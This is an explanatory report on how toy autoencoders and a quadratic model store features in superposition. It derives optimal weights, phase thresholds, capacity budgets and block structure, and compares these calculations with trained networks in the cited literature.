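# Explaining neural networks by the minimum of their training loss: what solvable toy models show

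## What does it mean to explain a network by solving its training objective?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, mostly weights that multiply the values passing from one layer to the next. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read its weights, but this doesn't show why they have those values. For some very small networks with simple data, called toy networks, researchers can write the loss as a formula in the weights and use algebra and calculus to find the weights that minimize it. If training produces weights with the same structure, a candidate explanation for that structure is that no other weights in that architecture give a lower loss. This is called an optimality explanation,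 and biologists have long explained the traits of organisms in the same way, with fitness in place of the loss.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four components: its architecture, its data, its task (the loss) and its learning rule, which covers the starting weights and the procedure that updates them. All four can be inspected, but Simon and colleagues argue that their interactions are difficult to understand. Part of their answer is to solve a simplified case exactly, then look for the same mechanisms in larger systems, as physicists do with the hydrogen atom. Calculating the lowest loss requires the architecture, the data and the task, but not the learning rule. Ignoring the learning rule makes the problem tractable, but also causes most of the doubts about what the answer explains.

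The expected loss is the average loss over the whole distribution of possible inputs, rather than over a finite sample. A global minimum, or loss-optimal solution, is a set of weights that makes the expected loss as low as the architecture allows. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and most training methods move the weights a small step in the opposite direction. At a critical point every slope is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient stops there. A critical point can be a global minimum, a local minimum (lower than its surroundings but not the lowest point overall), or a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

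### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues built a very small autoencoder to study why single neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated things. They suspected that networks store more properties of the input than they have neurons.

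The input is a list of $n$ features, the numbers $x_1$ to $x_n$. In a real network, a feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, though Elhage and colleagues concede that they have no fully satisfactory definition. This problem doesn't arise in the toy network, because the experimenter creates the features. Each feature is zero with probability $1-p$, called the sparsity, and otherwise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Sparsity is usually high because most properties of the world are absent most of the time. For example, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King.

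The network multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ to get a hidden vector of $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then uses the same matrix, transposed, to get back to $n$ numbers:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The bias $b$ is a list of $n$ constants, which among other things lets the network output the average value of a feature that it does not store. Training minimises the expected squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for each feature:

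$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2\Big].$$

The weight $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. It models how some properties of the input help a network with its task far more than others.

Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction in the hidden layer that stands for feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature fully and 0 if it drops the feature. To read feature $j$ back, the network takes the dot product of the hidden vector with $W_j$. If $W_i$ and $W_j$ are perpendicular, feature $i$ contributes nothing to that reading. If they overlap, feature $i$ changes the estimate of feature $j$, and the resulting error is called interference. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than $m$ features has to use overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

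Superposition is a property of feature directions, and the responses of individual neurons can be misleading evidence of it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features that lie along the axes of two neurons. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. In addition to overlap, their definition requires that some decoder can recover every feature to within a stated tolerance.

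The set-up is still widely used. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) presents the expected squared error of this network as the mainstream approach to the subject. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same network with equal importances and distinguishes partial representation, where the network stores more than $m$ features but not all $n$, from full representation, where it stores all $n$.

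To analyse such a network, a researcher first specifies the data, the architecture and the loss, then finds the minimum of the expected loss. Where a full minimisation is too hard, the researcher instead writes down a few plausible arrangements of the weights, calculates the loss of each and picks the one with the lowest loss. Finally, the researcher trains actual networks and checks their weights against the calculated ones. Elhage and colleagues compared candidates to map which arrangement has the lowest loss for two features in one dimension. Comparing candidates gives a weaker result than a full minimisation, since the best candidate may not be the best of all possible weights.

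### The linear autoencoder

Without the ReLU the output is $W^\top W x + b$, and here the minimisation is complete. The output for feature $j$ is $b_j + \sum_i (W_j\cdot W_i)\,x_i$. The best bias makes the average error zero, which leaves only the variation of the features around their means. Because the features are independent, the errors they cause add up with no cross terms, and the expected loss is

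$$L = v\Big[\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2\Big],$$

where $v = p/3 - p^2/4$ is the variance of a single feature. Elhage and colleagues, who state the expression in brackets for normally distributed inputs, call the first sum feature benefit and the second interference. The first falls as the network represents more features at full length, and the second grows as their directions overlap. They adapted the formula from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, who found the same division in linear networks with separate weights into and out of the hidden layer.

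Sparsity affects the loss only through $v$, which multiplies everything else. It changes the size of the loss but does not move the minimum, so a linear autoencoder has the same optimal weights whether its features are almost always or almost never active.

Two features and one hidden dimension are enough to show the balance. Suppose the network already stores feature 1 at full length. Leaving feature 2 out costs $I_2$ (in units of $v$). Storing it along the same line with squared length $t$ changes the cost to

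$$I_2 + (I_1 - I_2)\,t + I_2\,t^2.$$

If feature 1 is more important, any $t$ above zero raises the loss, because interference adds more to the loss than representing feature 2 removes. If feature 2 is more important, a small $t$ lowers the loss, so storing only feature 1 is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss can still fall. Feature 2 can point either way along the line without changing the loss, because the interference is squared in the formula. A ReLU makes the direction matter because it sets negative outputs to zero, which removes the interference between features that point in opposite directions.

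For any number of features, the answer follows from Eckart and Young's theorem on approximating a matrix by one of lower rank. The loss measures the distance, weighted by importance, between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix, which would reproduce every feature perfectly. But $W^\top W$ has rank at most $m$, and the theorem implies that the bracketed expression cannot fall below the sum of the $n-m$ smallest importances. The network reaches that bound by representing the $m$ most important features as perpendicular unit vectors and setting the other columns of $W$ to zero.

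So the optimum keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. Elhage and colleagues conclude that superposition is never optimal in a linear model, which is right when importances differ. When they are all equal, overlapping arrangements can match perpendicular ones but never beat them. For example, two features that share one dimension at $W = (1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2)$ give exactly the same loss as dropping one of them. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a related network without a bias, where the best linear loss and the best loss without superposition are both of order $pm$.

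This solution is principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions along which it varies most. Weighting the error on feature $i$ by $I_i$ has the same effect as scaling the feature so that its variance is $I_i$ times as large, so the most important features become the directions of greatest variance.

Elhage and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The formula predicts that the network keeps the first five features, leaving about 17% of the loss it would have if it stored nothing. In their experiments, the linear model always learned the most important features, one for each hidden dimension.

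A proof by Baldi and Hornik (1989) explains this agreement. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, they found every critical point of the loss for a linear network with separate encoder and decoder matrices. Up to a change of coordinates in the hidden layer, the loss has one minimum, the projection onto the top $m$ principal directions, and every other critical point is a saddle. Leaving aside degenerate cases, each critical point corresponds to a choice of $m$ principal directions out of $n$. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, there are 15,504 choices, and all but one give saddles.

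In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) count the ways to lower the loss from each saddle point. There is one for every pair of a direction the network keeps and a stronger direction it leaves out. For example, a network that keeps directions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 can lower its loss only by exchanging 6 for 5. Baldi separately noted that the saddles with the lowest loss are the hardest to leave because they have so few ways down. Gradient descent could in principle stop at a saddle, but Baldi and Hornik thought this unlikely in practice, based on simulations.

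Having no local minima is a special property, even among linear networks. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) lists as common misconceptions the beliefs that the problem is convex (bowl-shaped, with no saddles) and that linear networks never have local minima. Fixing some of the connections between layers can be enough to create them.

### Being optimal, and being there because it is optimal

The claim that a structure is optimal is different from the claim that a network has the structure because it is optimal. Optimality is a mathematical property of the loss function and would hold even if nobody ever trained the network. Explaining how particular weights came about also requires the learning rule, which the calculation of the optimum leaves out.

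For the linear autoencoder, the second claim is well supported. Saxe and colleagues analyzed gradient descent and showed that a small disturbance moves the network away from every fixed point except the one with the $m$ strongest components. Even here, the minimum does not determine all the weights. Multiplying the encoder by any invertible $m \times m$ matrix and the decoder by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, so the loss determines which subspace the network keeps but not how the hidden neurons divide it up. Baldi and Hornik expected that division to look random, and suggested that this was why people who ran earlier simulations had not noticed the connection with principal components.

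An explanation can also attribute a result to the wrong objective. Kunin and colleagues began their work after reading a surprising claim, supported by a theorem and an experiment, that trained linear autoencoders recover the individual principal directions and not just the subspace they span. The symmetry just described makes that impossible for the plain loss. In the code, they found that training also included a common penalty on the squared size of the weights. This penalty breaks the symmetry, so a standard matrix factorisation of the decoder gives the principal directions. The observation was sound, but it depended on a term missing from the stated loss. After they wrote to the theorem's author, he retracted it.

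Learning speed is another rival explanation for which components a network represents. Saxe and colleagues found that the time a linear network needs to learn a component is inversely proportional to the component's strength. A network whose training stops early will therefore have learned the strongest components but not the weaker ones. This looks like the result of allocating limited capacity to the most important components, but the network may have had room for the weaker ones and not yet learned them.

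Even if a structure would be optimal for a network with too few neurons to give each feature its own, a shortage of neurons may not have caused it. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and others on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Some neurons in these networks still respond to several features, because the random starting weights happened to favor the same neuron for each of those features and a penalty during training preserved the arrangement.

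Baldi and Hornik expected their result to be harder to extend to nonlinear networks, and superposition only lowers the loss when the network has a nonlinearity. So calculating a minimum for the ReLU autoencoder does not prove that gradient descent will find it, which leaves open whether the trained networks are at the optimum.

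## When is it optimal to store two features in one dimension?

The smallest ReLU network in which superposition could lower the loss has two features and one hidden dimension. Its weight matrix is two numbers, $W = [w_1, w_2]$. The hidden layer is one number, $h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1h + b_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2h + b_2)$. Elhage and colleagues compared the losses of three settings of the weights. $W = [1, 0]$ stores feature 1 and drops feature 2, and $W = [0, 1]$ does the reverse. $W = [1, -1]$ stores both features in opposite directions along the same line, which is called an antipodal pair. The resulting phase diagram shows which setting has the lowest loss at each level of sparsity and importance.

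### Dropping a feature or sharing the dimension

Suppose feature 1 is at least as important as feature 2, so that if the network drops one, it should be feature 2. With $W = [1, 0]$ and $b_1 = 0$, the first output is exactly $x_1$. The second output is the constant $b_2$. Its best value is the mean of $x_2$, $p/2$, which leaves the variance of $x_2$ (the mean square $p/3$ minus the squared mean $p^2/4$):

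$$L_{\text{drop}} = I_2\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

The antipodal pair has $h = x_1 - x_2$. With both biases set to zero, its outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If neither feature is active, both outputs are correctly zero. If only feature 1 is active, the first output is $x_1$ and the ReLU replaces the $-x_1$ in the second output with zero, so both are correct. The same holds when only feature 2 is active.

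Errors arise only when both features are active. For example, if $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.4. In general both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is $\int_0^1 u^2 \cdot 2(1-u)\,du = 1/6$, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so

$$L_{\text{pair}} = (I_1 + I_2)\,\frac{p^2}{6}.$$

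In the linear autoencoder, sparsity made no difference to the optimal weights. Here it does, because dropping feature 2 causes an error whenever that feature is active, while the pair causes one only when the two features coincide. If the features become ten times rarer, the first cost falls by a factor of about ten and the second by a factor of a hundred. Setting $L_{\text{pair}} < L_{\text{drop}}$, dividing by $p$ and multiplying by 12 gives $2(I_1 + I_2)p < I_2(4 - 3p)$, so the pair has the lower loss when

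$$p < \frac{4I_2}{2I_1 + 5I_2}.$$

For equal importances, the threshold is $4/7$ (about 0.571), so two equally important features should share the dimension even if each is active on slightly more than half of all inputs. For $I_1 = 1$ and $I_2 = 0.1$, the threshold is $0.4/2.5 = 0.16$. The threshold is lower because sharing also damages feature 1, and the loss weights that damage by $I_1$. If feature 2 is hundreds of times less important than feature 1, the threshold is close to $2I_2/I_1$, so a minor feature is worth storing only if it is very rare.

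If feature 2 is more important, the labels swap and the threshold becomes $4I_1/(2I_2 + 5I_1)$. When the importance ratio is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the region where the pair is optimal is symmetric. Its highest point is at equal importance and $p = 4/7$, where it meets the two regions where the network keeps only one feature.

### A first-order transition

With both importances equal to 1, the losses are $L_{\text{drop}} = p/3 - p^2/4$ and $L_{\text{pair}} = p^2/3$. Both equal about 0.109 at $p = 4/7$. As $p$ rises past that point, the minimum loss switches from $L_{\text{pair}}$ to $L_{\text{drop}}$. The minimum loss is continuous there, but its slope drops from $8/21$ to $1/21$ and the weights jump from $[1, -1]$ to $[1, 0]$. Physicists call this a first-order transition because one distinct state replaces another as the most favorable, as steam replaces liquid water at the boiling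 point. Elhage and colleagues call the transition in their theoretical diagram first-order for this reason, though they use "phase change" for any discontinuous change and not in the strict sense, which requires an infinitely large system.

However, when we compare only fixed candidates, any change in the optimum looks sudden, even if the true minimum moves gradually from one arrangement to the other. To show that the jump is real, we need to know the loss at all the weights in between. A jump in the smallest network also does not imply one in large networks. With 10,000 features, *Emergent phases of superposition* finds that the fraction of features represented grows continuously with the width of the hidden layer until it reaches one.

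### Without a bias

Many analyses of this network leave out the bias to simplify the algebra. The output for a dropped feature is then zero instead of the feature's mean, and the cost of dropping feature 2 rises to $I_2\,p/3$. The cost of the pair doesn't change, because its biases were already zero. The pair now beats dropping whenever $p < 2I_2/(I_1 + I_2)$, a higher threshold than before:

| $I_2/I_1$ | Pair beats dropping below, with a bias | Pair beats dropping below, without a bias |
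|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p = 0.571$ | $p = 1$ |
| 0.5 | $p = 0.444$ | $p = 0.667$ |
| 0.2 | $p = 0.267$ | $p = 0.333$ |
| 0.1 | $p = 0.160$ | $p = 0.182$ |

At equal importance, a network without a bias has a better alternative than dropping a feature. With $W = [1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2]$, both outputs equal the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The outputs don't show which feature is active, but each error is only half the difference between the two features. The total expected loss is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(x_1 - x_2)^2] = p/3 - p^2/4$. This equals the loss from dropping a feature in a network with a bias, so the pair has the higher loss above $p = 4/7$ here too. The overlap partly replaces the missing bias, since a positive contribution from one feature raises the output for the other towards its average.

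Tom McGrath found this arrangement and described it in a comment published with the article by Elhage and colleagues. He calculated the exact expected loss for two features and one dimension, ignoring biases. He treated the zeros in the data as point masses and integrated only over the inputs where the ReLU's output is positive. This gave him a formula for the loss at any weights, so he could look for minima without choosing candidates first. He found the two roughly equal weights when both features are important and often active, and called this the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realized this could be a solution unless the features were correlated.

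*Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (Gerraty, 2023) finds all the critical points of the same bias-free network at equal importance. Setting both weights to zero gives a maximum. The other critical points are the aligned solution, with both weights at $1/\sqrt2$ or both at $-1/\sqrt2$, and an antipodal pair whose weights are slightly longer than 1. In this report's notation, each has squared length $(8 - 5p)/(8 - 6p)$. Weights longer than 1 overshoot when a single feature is active, but they reduce the error when both are.

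Both arrangements are local minima at every activation probability strictly between 0 and 1, and their losses cross at $p \approx 0.582$. This confirms that the transition is first-order in this case, because the two minima stay separate and only their ranking changes. The simple comparison with weights of length 1 put the crossing at 0.571, close to this value. With only the three original candidates, however, it would have given the wrong minimum above the threshold, because $W = [1, 0]$ is not a critical point of the bias-free loss. A small positive $w_2$ always lowers that loss.

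Readers of a phase diagram therefore need to know whether its candidate solutions include a bias. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a bias for this experiment, but their article lists the theoretical candidates by their weights alone, without giving bias values, and leaves the loss formulas to a separate notebook. With these three candidates, the two conventions should be easy to tell apart when the features are about equally important, because the superposition region extends to $p = 1$ without a bias and stops at $p = 4/7$ with one.

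The same choice affects an example by Shi and colleagues, whose two features are either on or off. If the network outputs zero for a dropped feature, dropping one feature gives an expected loss of $p$ and storing both in one dimension gives $2p^2$, so storing both is better when $p < 1/2$. They caution that predicting the mean would do better than outputting zero. That reduces the loss from dropping a feature to $p(1-p)$ and lowers the threshold to $1/3$. By contrast, *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* can omit the bias with little effect on the loss, because its features are symmetric around zero and so have a mean of zero.

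### The trained networks

To test the theoretical diagram, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension across a grid of settings. They fixed the importance of feature 1 at 1, varied the importance of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both features from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. They colored the map by the length of the vector for feature 2 and by how much it overlapped with feature 1.

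The trained map shows the predicted regions, with seemingly abrupt changes between them. The article shows the two maps together but reports no measure of agreement, so readers have to judge the match by eye. McGrath and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research each reproduced the experiment with their own code, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the pattern. Sachan also found that the diagram looks quite different with other activation functions.

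Another comparison was less tidy. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* trained the bias-free version with feature 2 between zero and five times as important as feature 1, and also calculated the losses of fixed candidates. Its author describes the trained diagram as quite noisy and says that the theoretical one is close but not a perfect match. (The post also adds a penalty on large weights, which makes superposition less favorable.)

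Some of the disagreement may come from the candidates and some from training. McGrath found that in part of the diagram the minimum moves smoothly as sparsity changes, and he attributes the blurred area where the three regions meet to this movement. He also found settings with two separate minima. In some of these, the global minimum had a considerably smaller basin of attraction, so training reaches it from fewer starting points. If several of the ten networks at a grid point end in the worse minimum, discarding one still leaves others, and averaging the rest produces an intermediate color. A blurred boundary in the averaged map could therefore mean either that the optimum changes gradually or that training runs reach different minima.

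### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features and two hidden dimensions. Two of the features have importance 1 and the third, "extra" feature varies. Two dimensions can't represent three independent features without losing some combination of them, so they label each arrangement by the direction in feature space that $W$ ignores:

- $[0,0,1]$: the network drops the extra feature.
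- $[1,0,0]$: the network drops one of the ordinary features.
- $[0,1,1]$: the extra feature forms an antipodal pair with an ordinary one.
- $[1,1,0]$: the two ordinary features form an antipodal pair and the extra feature has a dimension to itself.

The losses follow from the two-feature formulas, because a feature with its own dimension adds no error. If the extra feature is less important than the others, the network either drops it or pairs it with one of them. With a bias, it pairs them when $p$ is below $4I_3/(2 + 5I_3)$, the same threshold as before. If the extra feature is more important, it always gets its own dimension. The ordinary features then share the other dimension when $p$ is below $4/7$, and above that the network drops one of them. This boundary does not depend on the importance of the extra feature, whereas in the two-feature network the second feature takes over the only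 dimension once it is important enough.

The comparison leaves out a fifth arrangement, in which $W$ ignores $[1,1,1]$ and all three features overlap. If the features are equally important, their vectors are 120 degrees apart, pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The omission looks serious because the same article later calls this triangle the optimal strategy for three features of equal importance and sparsity.

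A direct calculation suggests that the omission is harmless here, at least with vectors of length 1 and zero biases. When only one feature is active, the triangle makes no error, because the other two outputs are negative and the ReLU removes them. When two are active, each interferes with the other at half strength, and their squared errors add up to $1/8$ on average, compared with $1/3$ for an antipodal pair. But in the triangle any two of the three features can interfere, not just one pair. With all importances equal to 1, the triangle has a loss of $3p^2/8 + p^3/8$, while a pair plus a dedicated dimension has a loss of $p^2/3$. The pair arrangement also has lower loss when the importance of the extra feature is higher or lower. The difference comes entirely from inputs with more than one active feature, since both arrangements have zero loss on all other inputs.

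Adjusting the lengths and biases could still favor the triangle when features are common, but not when they are very rare, because these adjustments change the loss only by terms of order $p^3$ or smaller.

### Better weights outside the list

The best of the three candidates may not be the best of all possible weights. Even in the two-feature network with a bias, it is easy to find weights with a lower loss than all three.

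When two features are equally important and $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, dropping one entirely is never exactly optimal. In a linear autoencoder with the best biases, every $W$ of length 1 gives the same loss as dropping a feature. One such vector is $W = [0.92, 0.38]$. Its best linear bias for feature 1 is about $-0.10p$, so the linear network outputs a negative number for feature 1 when both features are zero. A ReLU changes that output to zero, the correct value, and can't increase the error on any other input because no feature is ever negative. The loss is therefore strictly lower than that of $W = [1, 0]$, which drops feature 2. The improvement is small, at least 0.6% when $p = 4/7$.

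The antipodal pair $W = [1, -1]$ isn't exactly optimal. For $I_1 = 1$ and $I_2 = 0.1$, dropping feature 2 and storing it at full length both give a loss of 0.00469 at the threshold activation probability $p = 0.16$. Shortening the second vector slightly, to $W = [1, -0.9]$, reduces the loss to 0.00448, even with the biases still at zero. The network then reproduces feature 2 a little less accurately, but feature 2 interferes less with the more important feature 1. Sharing the dimension is therefore still better than dropping feature 2 at activation probabilities slightly above 0.16.

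## How does the optimum divide dimensions among features of unequal importance?

The pair $W = [1, -0.9]$ gives the more important feature slightly more than half of the shared dimension. To say how much more, and to handle many features at once, we need a measure of how much of the hidden layer each feature uses. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this measure capacity:

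$$C_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name feature dimensionality.

Capacity lies between 0 and 1 because the denominator includes the numerator as its $j = i$ term, and the other terms can't be negative. It equals 1 when $W_i$ is perpendicular to every other feature vector. A feature with a zero vector has capacity 0 by convention. In the antipodal pair $[1, -1]$, each feature has capacity $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In $[1, -0.9]$, the capacities are about 0.55 and 0.45.

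### Why the capacities sum to at most m

With one hidden dimension, the formula reduces to $w_i^2/\sum_j w_j^2$, so the capacities always sum to 1. With $m$ dimensions, they sum to at most $m$. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this bound using the $m \times m$ matrix $F = WW^\top$, which measures how heavily the feature vectors cover each direction of the hidden layer.

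Suppose $F$ is invertible, and replace each $W_i$ by $\tilde W_i = F^{-1/2}W_i$. This stretches the directions that the vectors cover thinly and shrinks those that they cover heavily. In the new coordinates the coverage is even ($\tilde W\tilde W^\top$ is the identity matrix), so the squared lengths of the new vectors sum to exactly $m$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\lVert W_i\rVert^4 = \big(F^{1/2}W_i \cdot F^{-1/2}W_i\big)^2 \le \big(W_i^\top F W_i\big)\,\lVert\tilde W_i\rVert^2.$$

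The first factor on the right is $\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2$, the denominator of $C_i$. Each capacity is therefore at most $\lVert\tilde W_i\rVert^2$, and the total is at most $m$. If the feature vectors span fewer than $m$ dimensions, the same argument limits the total to that smaller number.

A network's total capacity can also be below the limit. For example, two vectors of equal length at 45 degrees in a plane have capacities of $2/3$ each, for a total of $4/3$ out of a possible 2.

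### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues treat the $m$ dimensions as a fixed total capacity that the network divides among its features. Let $L$ be the lowest loss the network can reach when each feature $i$ has capacity $C_i$. The marginal loss reduction of feature $i$ is $g_i = -\partial L/\partial C_i$, the rate at which this loss falls as the feature gets more capacity.

Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ of capacity from feature 1 to feature 2 changes the loss by $\varepsilon(g_1 - g_2)$. If both features have fractional capacity, the transfer could go in either direction. At the minimum neither direction can lower the loss, so $g_1 = g_2$. A feature that already has a whole dimension can't receive more, so its marginal reduction may be higher than that of the sharing features. A feature with no capacity has none to give up, so its marginal reduction may be lower. The optimum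 therefore has a single threshold $\mu$:

- $C_i = 1$ requires $g_i \ge \mu$.
- $0 < C_i < 1$ requires $g_i = \mu$.
- $C_i = 0$ requires $g_i \le \mu$.

This is why the most important features tend to get a whole dimension each and the least important get none, while a group in between shares dimensions. The argument doesn't depend on the exact formula for capacity, but it does assume that extra capacity never raises the loss and that every division of the budget can be achieved by some weight matrix. For the formula above, Scherlis and colleagues prove that such a matrix exists for any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that sums to $m$. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to single neurons in large language and vision models.

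Equal marginal reductions give a minimum only if returns diminish, meaning that $g_i$ falls as $C_i$ grows. If returns increase, transferring capacity between two features that share dimensions makes the next transfer in the same direction reduce the loss more, until one feature has a whole dimension or the other has nothing. Because $m$ is a whole number, every feature ends up with capacity 0 or 1, and there is no superposition. Whether features share dimensions therefore depends on the shape of the loss, which varies between models.

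### The quadratic model

Scherlis and colleagues chose a model they could solve completely. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squares, $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, from $n$ features using only $m$ neurons. Each neuron squares its input and the network adds up the results, so its output is $\lVert Wx\rVert^2 + b$. The coefficient $v_i$ serves as the importance of feature $i$, though it is part of the target, not a weight in the loss like $I_i$. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1.

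The error of the network is a combination of squares $x_i^2$ and products $x_ix_j$. A product of two different features always has variance 1. A square has variance $k - 1$, where $k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

$$L = (k-1)\sum_i(\ell_i - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i\ne j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2,$$

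where $\ell_i = \lVert W_i\rVert^2$. The first sum is the error in the squares that the target contains. The second comes from products that the target does not contain but that the network adds whenever two feature vectors overlap. Higher kurtosis puts more weight on the first sum, which makes overlap relatively cheap.

By the definition of capacity, the overlaps of feature $i$ with all the others contribute $\ell_i^2(1/C_i - 1)$ to the second sum. The loss therefore depends on $W$ only through the lengths and capacities, and each feature has its own separate term. For a given capacity, the best squared length is $\ell_i = (k-1)v_i/(k - 3 + 2/C_i)$, and the marginal loss reduction becomes

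$$g_i = 2\left(\frac{\ell_i}{C_i}\right)^2 = 2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)\,C_i + 2}\right)^2.$$

Capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by $k - 3$. If the kurtosis $k$ is above 3, returns to capacity diminish, and sharing dimensions among features can be optimal. If it is below 3, returns increase, and the $m$ features with the largest coefficients each get a whole dimension.

When the kurtosis is exactly 3, as for a normal distribution, the loss is twice the squared distance between $W^\top W$ and the diagonal matrix of the coefficients $v_i$. As in the linear autoencoder, Eckart and Young's theorem implies that the optimum keeps the features with the $m$ largest $v_i$. If the $v_i$ are all equal, every division that uses the whole budget gives the same loss.

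Above the threshold, setting the marginal reductions of the sharing features equal means that $\ell_i/C_i$ has the same value $\lambda$ for all of them. Solving for capacity gives

$$C_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i/\lambda - 2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The network drops features with $v_i$ below $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and gives a whole dimension to those with $v_i$ above $\lambda$. The value of $\lambda$ follows from the requirement that the capacities sum to $m$. This is a full minimization, not a comparison of candidates.

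### Why sparse features tend to exceed the threshold

A feature that is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise equals $+a$ or $-a$ with equal probability has variance $pa^2$, so a variance of 1 requires $a^2 = 1/p$. Its kurtosis is then $pa^4 = 1/p$, which exceeds 3 whenever $p$ is below $1/3$. For example, a feature that is active on one input in ten has a kurtosis of 10.

Making a centered feature inactive with probability $1-p$ divides its kurtosis by $p$. A uniform distribution around zero has kurtosis $9/5$, so its sparse version has kurtosis $9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6. If the active values follow a normal distribution, any sparsity raises the kurtosis above 3. Whether a feature crosses the threshold therefore depends on both how often it is active and how its active values are distributed. The kurtosis threshold doesn't carry over directly to the ReLU autoencoder,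 whose features are never negative and whose task is different.

### Four features in two dimensions

Suppose four features have coefficients 6, 3, 2 and 0.5, and the hidden layer has two dimensions. Each feature takes the values $0$ and $\pm a$ as above with $p = 1/9$, so $k = 9$ and the capacity formula becomes $C_i = (4v_i/\lambda - 1)/3$. If feature 1 takes a whole dimension and feature 4 gets nothing, features 2 and 3 share the other dimension, which requires $\lambda = 4$. This value is consistent with the assumed allocation because 6 is above $\lambda$ and 0.5 is below $2\lambda/(k-1) = 1$.

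| Feature | Coefficient $v_i$ | Capacity $C_i$ | Squared length $\ell_i$ | Marginal reduction $g_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 8/3 | 32 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The loss is about 20.7. Keeping only features 1 and 2 would give a loss of 34, and dividing the shared dimension equally would give at least 26.

The division changes with sparsity. When the kurtosis is 4 or less ($p$ at least 0.25), feature 3 gets nothing, so a kurtosis above 3 makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. When the kurtosis is between 4 and 19, features 2 and 3 share a dimension. Above 19 ($p$ below about 0.053), feature 4 joins them. Feature 1 keeps its own dimension however sparse the features are, because its coefficient is larger than the sum of the other three.

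Scherlis and colleagues drew the phase diagram for six features and three neurons, with five coefficients equal to 1 and the sixth varying. Below the kurtosis threshold, the sixth feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as its coefficient passes 1, while above the threshold it rises continuously. At a kurtosis of 18, for example, their formulas give a rise that starts at a coefficient of about 0.18 and ends at about 2.1. The networks they trained showed the same general pattern, including those with ReLU in place of squaring.

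### Blocks

Scherlis and colleagues call a weight matrix efficient if its capacities sum to exactly $m$, and they show that all such matrices have the same structure. The features fall into blocks that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces of the hidden layer, so features in different blocks don't interfere. Within a block, the feature vectors cover every direction of their subspace equally, an arrangement called a tight frame. The capacities in a block sum to the dimension of its subspace, which is a whole number.

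The structure follows from the proof of the bound. The total reaches $m$ only if the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds with equality for every feature, which requires every feature vector $W_i$ to be an eigenvector of $F$, with $FW_i = \lambda_i W_i$. Because $F$ is symmetric, feature vectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular. Features with the same eigenvalue form a block, and each has capacity $\ell_i/\lambda_i$, so within a block a longer vector means more capacity. In the example above, feature 1 is a block of its own with eigenvalue 6, and features 2 and 3 form a block with eigenvalue 4.

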